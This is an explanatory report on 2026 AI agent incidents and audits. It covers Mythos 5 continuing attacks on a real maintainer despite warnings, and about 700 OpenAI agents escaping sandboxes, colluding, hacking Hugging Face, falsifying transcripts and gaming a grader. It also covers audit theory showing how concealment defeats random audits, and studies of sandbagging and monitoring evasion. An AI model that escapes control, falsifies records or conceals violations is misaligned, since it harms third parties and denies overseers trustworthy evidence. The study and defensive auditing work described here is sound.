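AISI restarted the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, using edited versions of the software's summary of the earlier history. The researchers first replaced misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 explicit or implicit clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program invented the results of its tool calls, so that nothing touched the real internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

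When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued attacking in each of the 25 replays. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

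In Anthropic's own incident, one explicit line about a live machine had completely stopped the original attack. Placement may explain part of the difference from AISI's result. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI put its warning in a summary, after which the model continued for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's scope reminders lost more than half their effect after three turns.

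Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted inconsistently with their answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked under conditions in which their answers indicated that an attack would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Some models may admit that an attack would cause harm more readily than they admit that the maintainer is real.

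This result is more awkward for self-audit than a biased answer would be, because a developer could ask the model in a separate conversation whether an action is harmful, get the right answer, and wrongly conclude that the agent would not take that action. The answer would help only if software used it to block the action. In the attacking runs, the agent explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of transcripts, depending on the model, even though it could have judged the harm correctly if asked.

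AISI also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models used to argue that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, although many human programmers keep such a file for their coding assistant. It sometimes cited the year 2026, as it had in Anthropic's incident. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of the invalid arguments supported continuing the attack, which AISI reads as a sign of motivated reasoning. This one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the maintainer was a real person, and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be invalid.

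Both investigations found that Mythos 5 became more insistent that its targets were simulated as a run went on. They used different incidents and questions, which makes the finding more credible. But they may share errors, because AISI used Claude Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify all the models' outputs, and Anthropic also used language models for grading.

### Where tester and developer differ

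AISI suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, whether or not the evidence supported them. It calls its evidence indirect because it lacked information about the training. Anthropic, which could examine the training, found in its September assessment that mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded this behaviour, it should have become more common. However, Anthropic doubts that these mild cases have much to do with the severe one, and it found no single cause.

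It did find a decision that probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. An outside investigator who had the transcripts and the model, but not the training records, could not have discovered this decision. The public knows about it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

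AISI and Anthropic disagree most clearly about newer models. AISI built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's simulation, which counted a wider range of severe actions, the figures were 82%, 31% and 33% respectively. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

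Anthropic supports the training explanation with a version of Mythos 5 that it trained on more exercises of this kind, which scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. AISI's evidence for the awareness explanation is that Mythos 5 considered whether the exercise might be a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised the possibility far more often, and such suspicions generally led models not to attack. Both explanations could be true. Better simulations alone may not distinguish between them, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will also behave well in the test. AISI is giving METR its transcripts and the access needed for a third review.

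## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR had already investigated an incident at OpenAI when AISI offered it access. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. Some of them discovered they could leave each other messages in an internal service that supplies software packages, and they exploited flaws in the same service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. Most of the agents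 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Terms set by the company under review

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between July 29 and August 16 and published their findings on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in detail.

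OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they weren't allowed to describe, and they stated that it had not. The deletions they mention include details of how OpenAI trained the internal model and how long the transcripts were. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. Their private version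 for OpenAI contained more than a hundred quotations.

The investigation's scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies, or ask how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

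### What each visit added

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, each time after they pointed out gaps in what they knew.

| Visit | Transcripts | Limit on use of the model | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | 40 million tokens a minute | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | 180 million | Types of message understood; most of the agents' activity missing |
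| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | 400 million | Main projects, leading agents and falsified records identified |

The investigators also received the contents of the main message board, which they sorted into more than 70,000 messages and files. The complete copy arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To find out how much this selection covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them to a transcript. OpenAI later repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the selection held roughly 30% of the activity.

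On August 3, before the second visit, the investigators had proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to keep using the existing transcripts and have the report describe their limits, because collecting the rest would take substantial time. After repeating the test, however, it offered a fuller set. This time it searched for every ExploitGym run between July 7 and 13 that contained the message board's address, which produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier selection. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six more to a likely author. Many transcripts lack a small part of the run, so the investigators estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

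This test was possible because the agents left two separate records, the messages and the transcripts. From the transcripts alone, the investigators could not have measured how many were missing.

The fuller set changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team learned of several key events only on the third visit, and understood many of them only on its last day. For example, the investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project before learning that PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction) was an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the review had ended after two days as planned, they would have missed both findings.

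The selection method probably contributed to this. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a larger effort to cheat on the benchmark, and a search for signs of intrusion is more likely to find agents that carried out the attack than agents that only worked on the cheating.

The rate limits determined how many searches the investigators could run. They ran twelve on the full set, and in each one a model read every transcript for one kind of behaviour. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were five million (an invented figure), twelve searches would involve 78 billion tokens. That would take more than 32 hours of a two-day visit at the first limit and a little over three hours at the last. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits. The filters that block hacking-related requests interfered with the analysis at first, and OpenAI had to switch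 them off.

OpenAI did not let the investigators run the internal model, which it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. It said its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators therefore could not restart a run with altered evidence to see whether the model still attacked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They relied mostly on written reasoning to determine the agents' motives, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

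### OpenAI's accounts and the outside report

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the investigators, who had not seen them in advance. The table compares both sets of findings with OpenAI's first account.

| | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI, August 26 | METR and Redwood, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 attacking |
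| Reason for the attack | To obtain test solutions | To look up solutions; also concern about the grader | Mainly to learn how the grader worked |
| Falsified records | Not discussed | No effect on the logs that graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts |
| Missed warnings | Not discussed | Several described | Outside the scope |

The scale surprised many people. Until then, the public had assumed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI, which had not published a figure itself, told the newspaper that METR's was accurate.

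The accounts also differ on the motive. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. But the investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected an automatic grader to check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers.

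OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes much of this explanation but names looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters to anyone who reviews agents because an agent that steals answers may leave an accurate record of the theft, while one that wants to fool a grader has a reason to alter the record.

OpenAI and the investigators also gave different impressions of how many agents objected. OpenAI quoted agents that had "walked away" from the group because they considered its actions unethical. The investigators found such agents too, but they also found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but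 none did.

The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, the investigators found clear evidence that agents had made the record of an action differ from what happened. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, since a successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript. They also found no sign that agents had managed to delete or rewrite earlier parts of a transcript.

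On other points, OpenAI's report is the only source. It says an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on July 7, a day before the agents built the message board they used for the attack. In its July account, OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, the alert that led to this discovery came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure.

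OpenAI disclosed facts that reflect badly on it without any legal duty to do so, as the newsletter Platformer pointed out. But METR and Redwood could not check whether the list of missed warnings was complete. They also could not verify OpenAI's claim that its current monitors, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. OpenAI, through its lawyers, hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Because OpenAI chose and paid CrowdStrike, CrowdStrike was less financially independent of OpenAI than METR was.

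The figures for impossible tasks show why an outside check could have been useful. OpenAI reported that none of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's grader accepted any correct answer, however the agent had obtained it, so the models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating.

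### An analyst that had taken part in the incident

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed trees of subagents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had been involved in the incident, and 122 of the transcripts in the final search came from its runs.

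The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, which was difficult because the messages made little sense without context and the analysis agents' reports were long and often buried the important findings. Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes that they were slow to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them still missed a case involving the agent that had founded the message board.

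Results also depended on how strictly a search defined the behaviour. The final search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria had produced a figure of around 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission and the attacker might have believed that the repository's owner had approved it too. The investigators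 did not catch either analysis agent in a plain lie, and they have no specific evidence that the model understated the deception on purpose.

The investigators give three reasons to worry about having relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. They expect that it made errors they haven't caught. They suspect that its choice of examples made the agents look less deceptive, or better coordinated, than they were. They also could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, because it had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation could have made it more likely to cooperate again. They did not notice it misleading them but are not confident that they would have.

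These worries affect some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents matches a plain text search for the message board's address, and most of the message count came from simple pattern matching. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, but an attack on a named company is fairly easy to recognise. The finding most open to doubt is that agents rarely tried to deceive people. It is based on a model finding few examples, and a model that reads agents charitably would find few even if more existed. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own search for severe deception had found nothing notable but was still under way.

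An AI analyst from another company would have had no part in the incident, but the studies of correlated errors suggest it would still have made many of the same mistakes.

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang word for poor-quality AI output. He wrote that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but were not good at explaining what those agents had done. Each could read only a tiny fraction of the data, and their explanations were often overconfident. He believes that agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand them, even with AI to help. The team argues that a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people working without AI could not have investigated an incident of this size in the time available.

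### How reliably AI audits AI

The METR team could not calculate a miss rate for its analysts because nobody knew the right answers. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. The transcripts came from METR's records of AI agents working on its test tasks. Hall and Thompson gave them to five models: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's original prompt so they could compare the results with METR's earlier test.

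At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. They caught around 80% of sandbagging cases, most of which researchers had created by telling models to sabotage a task and then editing those instructions out of the models' reasoning.

Every auditor recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest, noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and changed the library so that every submission would pass. The agent explained this plainly in its reasoning, which made the case easier to recognise than one where an agent doesn't mention its plan.

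Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with a different prompt. An investigator who depends on one company's model could still lose time this way, as the METR team did until OpenAI switched off its filters.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. When misbehaviour is rare, a false alarm rate of 5% means people would have to read many harmless transcripts for each real case.

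To estimate how common the behaviour is, nobody has to read all the flagged transcripts. If the auditor's error rates are known, the true share of bad runs is

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate).

For example, if an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags 12.5% of runs, the true share of bad runs is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. The formula works poorly for rare behaviour. If one run in a thousand were bad, the auditor would flag 5.075% of runs, only 0.075 percentage points more than if none were bad. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed false alarm rate would be larger than that difference.

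More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so an AI auditor can give a good idea of the attack's extent even if it makes some mistakes. A single agent that deceived a person would be much harder to find among 1,300 transcripts.

Hall and Thompson did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, and they have only begun to study whether a model is more lenient towards models from its own maker. Their auditors also had a simpler task than the METR team, because they checked transcripts for a known kind of misbehaviour, while the METR team had to work out what had happened across many runs.

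A benchmark inspired by Greenblatt's remark comes closer to that task. *How good are slop-vestigators* tested twelve models on the records of another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a little-known German wiki. People had already investigated that case and published a report. Each model had up to two hours to find out what had happened and write a report, without help from other agents. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, then scored each report on how many of 38 findings from the human report it covered and how well its summary conveyed the story.

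| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

Claude Opus 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance, because its software switched to the older model in the middle of several runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used as its analyst, was among the best available but still covered only about half of what the human investigators had reported. Its coverage rose from 29% after ten minutes to 48.6% after two hours. GPT-6 Astra seems to have found more than it reported. When the researchers asked for a longer report, its coverage rose by six percentage points, more than any other model's.

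OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. To test whether this reflected a bias towards their own maker, the researchers replaced every mention of OpenAI and GPT in the records with Anthropic and Claude. OpenAI's models remained about as unlikely to suggest an AI company. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a company more often in the altered version (24%, compared with 15%), but the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own maker. The test could have missed such a bias if a model recognised the agents' writing style despite the changed names.

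The benchmark scores models against the human report, so a model gets no credit for finding something the people missed. The models also received a fixed set of records, so the benchmark doesn't test the most valuable step in the Hugging Face investigation, which was noticing that most of the relevant transcripts were missing and asking for them.

### Objections to the terms, and METR's answer

Much of the criticism concerned the limits on the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that commentators asked why the investigators had only six days, and why OpenAI had restricted them to the attack on Hugging Face when its agents had also hacked through its own network. Other readers objected that the investigators had no access to the main model and had to rely on a participant in the incident to read the evidence. Some argued that a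 review is not independent if the company under review can delete passages from it and decide whether to invite the reviewers back.

The terms did not prevent unwelcome findings on the agreed questions. The investigators published a far higher agent count than the public had expected, contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive and reported that records had been falsified. OpenAI also gave them more time and data than it had first offered. The scope is a more serious problem because it excluded questions about OpenAI's own conduct, such as why staff let the tests continue after the June alert. The question OpenAI added was about a benchmark made by others.

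The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent", and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR thanking OpenAI for the transcripts and the conversations with its staff. In a footnote, the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These considerations affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions, but they do not list the decisions that the relationship influenced, so readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

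## Audits of an agent that may hide evidence

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the prospect of a check led them to change the evidence as well as their behaviour. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) study when random audits lead an agent that can hide evidence to prefer authorised behaviour. They conclude that more frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rules hide their violations better. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that this is a theoretical prediction, not a measurement of real agents.

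### The agent's choice

In Gans and Holden's theory, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into concealment. The provider, meaning the company that trains and runs the agent, commits in advance to a chance of an audit and a penalty for a detected violation. The argument can be followed in a simplified version, with symbols that are not the paper's own:

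- g is the agent's gain from the violation, compared with the authorised action.
- q is the chance of an audit.
- S is the sanction if the audit detects the violation.
- c is the agent's concealment effort, and k(c) is what that effort costs it.
- p(c) is the chance that an audit detects the violation despite the concealment. It falls as c rises.

If the authorised action pays 0, a violation pays on average

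g − q × S × p(c) − k(c).

The agent picks the effort that maximises this payoff, and breaks the rule if the maximum is above zero. A higher q lowers the payoff wherever an audit could still detect something, and never raises it. Some agents that had only a little to gain will therefore switch to the authorised action.

Now take an agent that breaks the rule at a low audit rate q1 and also at a higher rate q2, with best efforts c1 and c2. Each effort must cost the agent no more, sanction included, than the other effort would at the same audit rate:

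q1 × S × p(c1) + k(c1) ≤ q1 × S × p(c2) + k(c2)

q2 × S × p(c2) + k(c2) ≤ q2 × S × p(c1) + k(c1)

Adding the two lines cancels the concealment costs and leaves

(q2 − q1) × S × (p(c1) − p(c2)) ≥ 0.

Because q2 is larger than q1, p(c2) can't be larger than p(c1). An audit is therefore no more likely to detect the violation than before, and usually less likely. Concealment helps the agent only when an audit takes place, so it helps more when audits are frequent.

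The chance of catching an agent that still breaks the rules is q × p(c). One factor rises while the other falls, so the product can rise or fall. Gans and Holden give conditions under which it falls, and show that the harm such an agent causes to third parties can rise.

### An example with small numbers

In a hypothetical example, an agent loses 100 points if an audit detects its violation. An audit always detects an open violation but only 10% of concealed ones, and an agent loses 30 points by concealing a violation. Of 100 agents, half would gain 25 points from a violation and half would gain 50.

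| | Audit rate 20% | Audit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 20 | 50 |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 32 | 35 |
| Agents that would gain 25 | Violate openly | Follow the rules |
| Agents that would gain 50 | Violate openly | Violate and conceal |
| Violations | 100 | 50 |
| Violations detected, on average | 20 | 2.5 |

Violations fall by half, but detected violations fall by almost 90%, so a company that counted only the violations it detected would greatly overestimate how well the audits had worked.

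The provider could also raise the sanction. To deter every agent, the audit rate has to exceed

(the largest value of (g − k(c)) ÷ p(c)) ÷ S,

where the largest value is taken over all levels of concealment. For an agent that would gain 50 points, the ratio is 50 for an open violation and 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 for a concealed one. With a sanction of 100, even an audit of every run would not be enough. With a sanction of 10,000, the provider would need to audit only slightly more than 2% of runs. A court can't fine people more than they own, but a provider can write a penalty of any size into the score it uses for training.

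But if the agent could erase all the evidence for 30 points, p(c) would be 0 and the ratio would be infinite. The agent would keep 20 points regardless of the audit rate or the sanction.

### Secret audits and credit for stopping

Rare audits with severe penalties work only if the agent can't find out which runs the provider will audit. Suppose it could give up 5 points to learn this before acting. If the provider audits a fraction q of runs, an agent that would gain 50 points from breaking the rule could break it only in unaudited runs and earn (1 − q) × 50 − 5 on average. The provider would have to audit at least 90% of runs to make this unprofitable, however large the sanction. If the provider instead selects runs after they have ended, there is no selection for the agent to discover before it acts.

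When a task can't be done legitimately, cheating is never worse for the agent than stopping if stopping earns nothing, detection only forfeits the task's reward, and the attempt itself doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If the task were worth 50 points and the agent got 20 for stopping, cheating would be attractive only if the chance of detection were below 60%. None of the training exercises for the released version of Mythos 5 offered points for stopping.

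A low penalty for admitting a violation encourages an agent to disclose it, but also weakens the deterrent against committing it. Confession training does not penalise admissions at all. Gans and Holden propose a separate penalty for continuing after the violation, which can work if the agent must give up enough to continue without leaving evidence.

Gans and Holden use the theory to explain the Hugging Face incident. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would have meant losing only the credit for the task. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. OpenAI had also fixed its grader in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning how it worked. Gans and Holden conclude that the size of the sanction and the timing of the draw, both of which OpenAI controlled, had failed, but that the evidence of the main violation had survived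 the attempts to alter it. They can judge only the attempts that the investigators observed.

### Does a language model weigh detection against gain?

The theory requires an agent that knows the audit rate, compares expected payoffs and counts the sanction as a loss. Gans and Holden acknowledge that an AI agent may differ in two ways. A formal penalty may not change how the agent ranks its actions, and the agent may give up nothing to conceal violations if it uses the provider's resources. An agent that gives up nothing to conceal violations would hide them as well as it could at any audit rate.

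Some evidence suggests that agents break rules for gain. Harvard University (2026) describes a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business and were told to maximise profit. Nobody told them to behave unethically or told them not to, and they withheld refunds and colluded on prices. In a simulation by Rivasseau (2026), agents instructed to maximise a company's profit suppressed evidence of fraud in most instances. But an agent that breaks rules for profit doesn't necessarily change its behaviour when the chance of an audit changes.

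Concealment also occurs in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them.

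Other results fit the theory less well. The models in Ghosh's experiment disclosed all 55 of their cheats when asked for a final report, which an agent trying to avoid detection would not do. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini acted on a visible sign of an audit when planted text explicitly told it to, but did not establish that models do so unprompted. The Hugging Face agents fit better, because they made a great effort to defeat a check they only expected.

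The assumption about sanctions is probably the weakest. Gans and Holden assume that the provider writes the agent's objective. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) instead treats an agent's preferences as unknown, because behaviour emerges from training and isn't specified directly. A developer can subtract 10,000 points for a detected violation during training, but the finished model may not give detection the same weight when it acts.

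Penalties could still favour concealment even if the agent doesn't calculate its advantage. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models training as selection, in which behaviour that scores well becomes more common. Once the developer penalises detected cheating, the agent works honestly on tasks it can solve and cheats covertly on those it can't. Concealed cheating spreads only slightly later if it is very rare at first, because the delay grows with the logarithm of its initial rarity. If it starts out a thousand times rarer than open cheating, it takes only three times as long to take off as if it were ten times rarer. Under another common mathematical model of training, rarity can delay it much more.

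Developers have a chance to intervene before concealed cheating starts to rise quickly. In one worked example, that rise begins after 5.0 units of time. An audit of 200 episodes has an 80% chance of detecting the cheating after 4.6 units, and an audit of 500 episodes has the same chance after 3.1. Penalties may therefore encourage concealment even in models that never reason about audits, but the audit rates calculated for a rational agent would not apply to them.

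### Five conditions for a useful record

Gans and Holden reduce the evidence to a chance of detection. What a record must contain to support a finding is the subject of Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*. They set out five conditions, which would mean the following for the command that deletes 14 branches:

| Condition | What the record must show | A gap that would undermine the audit |
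|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The full command, the branch names and the server's response | The log shows that a git command ran, but not which branches it named |
| Lifecycle coverage | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals | The log omits that a reviewer blocked the first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Every fact that the relevant rule depends on | The rule requires the user's approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
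| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the user's request to the command | The log names the second agent that ran the command, but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against unnoticed changes | Someone could have edited the entry without leaving a sign |

Nian and colleagues' definition of policy checkability allows three verdicts: the agent complied with the rule, the agent violated it, or the record is insufficient to decide. A single missing field can make a rule undecidable, however many events the log contains. The definition covers only rules that software can check mechanically, so it would include "deleting a shared branch requires prior approval" but not "delete nothing that a colleague still needs".

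The researchers did not measure all five conditions on any one working system. Their closest evidence on current agents is a scan that found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them rated critical, in six open-source projects, including OpenHands. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses make a project's records less trustworthy, but they don't show how complete the records are. The researchers also checked earlier approaches to agent safety and auditing against the five conditions. None met all five, and only two protected records against unnoticed changes.

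Better records need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each tool call and writes a signed record of the call, its output and the decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks, but also 6 of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call, but not the whole chain of delegation.

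Investigators can recover only part of what a log omits. Nian and colleagues describe a method that places statistical patterns in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests, but identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time in a test that removed all agent identifiers. The method can't repair an altered record. The researchers built all three tools and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

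### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A false record defeats both self-audit and external review because both rely on that record. An agent that altered its record can give an account that matches the alteration. A fresh copy of the model or a team of outside experts will read the same false entries and may reach the same false conclusion. Being independent doesn't help the outside experts if the evidence of the violation is gone.

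*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes this point with an invented company whose agent matches invoices with orders and deliveries. In the first arrangement, the agent reviews itself, and its own account is the only evidence. In the second, the company's internal auditors use another agent to repeat the matching from logs that an operator could rewrite. The proposed grading system gives both arrangements the lowest grade, even though the second adds an audit team and another agent. Altered records can be detected only when an external firm works from logs in which any rewriting would show.

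Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- **Level 0:** Entries can change without anyone noticing.
- **Level 1:** The log is append-only, so the system adds entries but never deletes or reorders them.
- **Level 2:** Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. A change to one entry no longer matches the fingerprints after it.
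- **Level 3:** A digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the original system.

None of these levels is enough if the agent controls the program that writes the log, the storage or the signing key. A log is outside the agent's control when separate software records each call as it happens, stores the entry under an account the agent can't use, and keeps the signing key where the agent can't access it. The agent's permissions must also stay limited during the run, because gaining administrator rights may let it control the log.

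A protected log can still have gaps, and a second record from a different system helps reveal them. In the branch example, the server could keep its own list of deletions for a reviewer to compare with the agent's transcript.

Such a record can reduce the number of audits a provider needs. In the numerical example, an audit detected 10% of concealed violations, and a sanction of 100 could not deter the agents that would gain 50 points. If an independent log raised detection to 50%, the ratio for a concealed violation would fall from 200 to 40, which is below the ratio of 50 for an open one. The provider could then deter all the agents with the same sanction by auditing slightly more than half of the runs.

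External reviewers need protection against tampering by the company as well as by its agent. An employee may still be able to edit or delete a log that the agent can't change. If an outside party holds cryptographic fingerprints of the log entries, made at the time of the run, reviewers can check whether the company has changed the entries it later hands over.

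## Rules and proposals for independent assessment

An outside party can hold fingerprints of a company's logs only if the company agrees. Most external review of AI agents has had the same weakness, because the companies under review decided whether to invite anyone and on what terms. In the most regular arrangement so far, Anthropic reports on the risks of its own models and the nonprofit evaluator METR publishes a review of the report. In autumn 2026, several companies promised to let outsiders see more.

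### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

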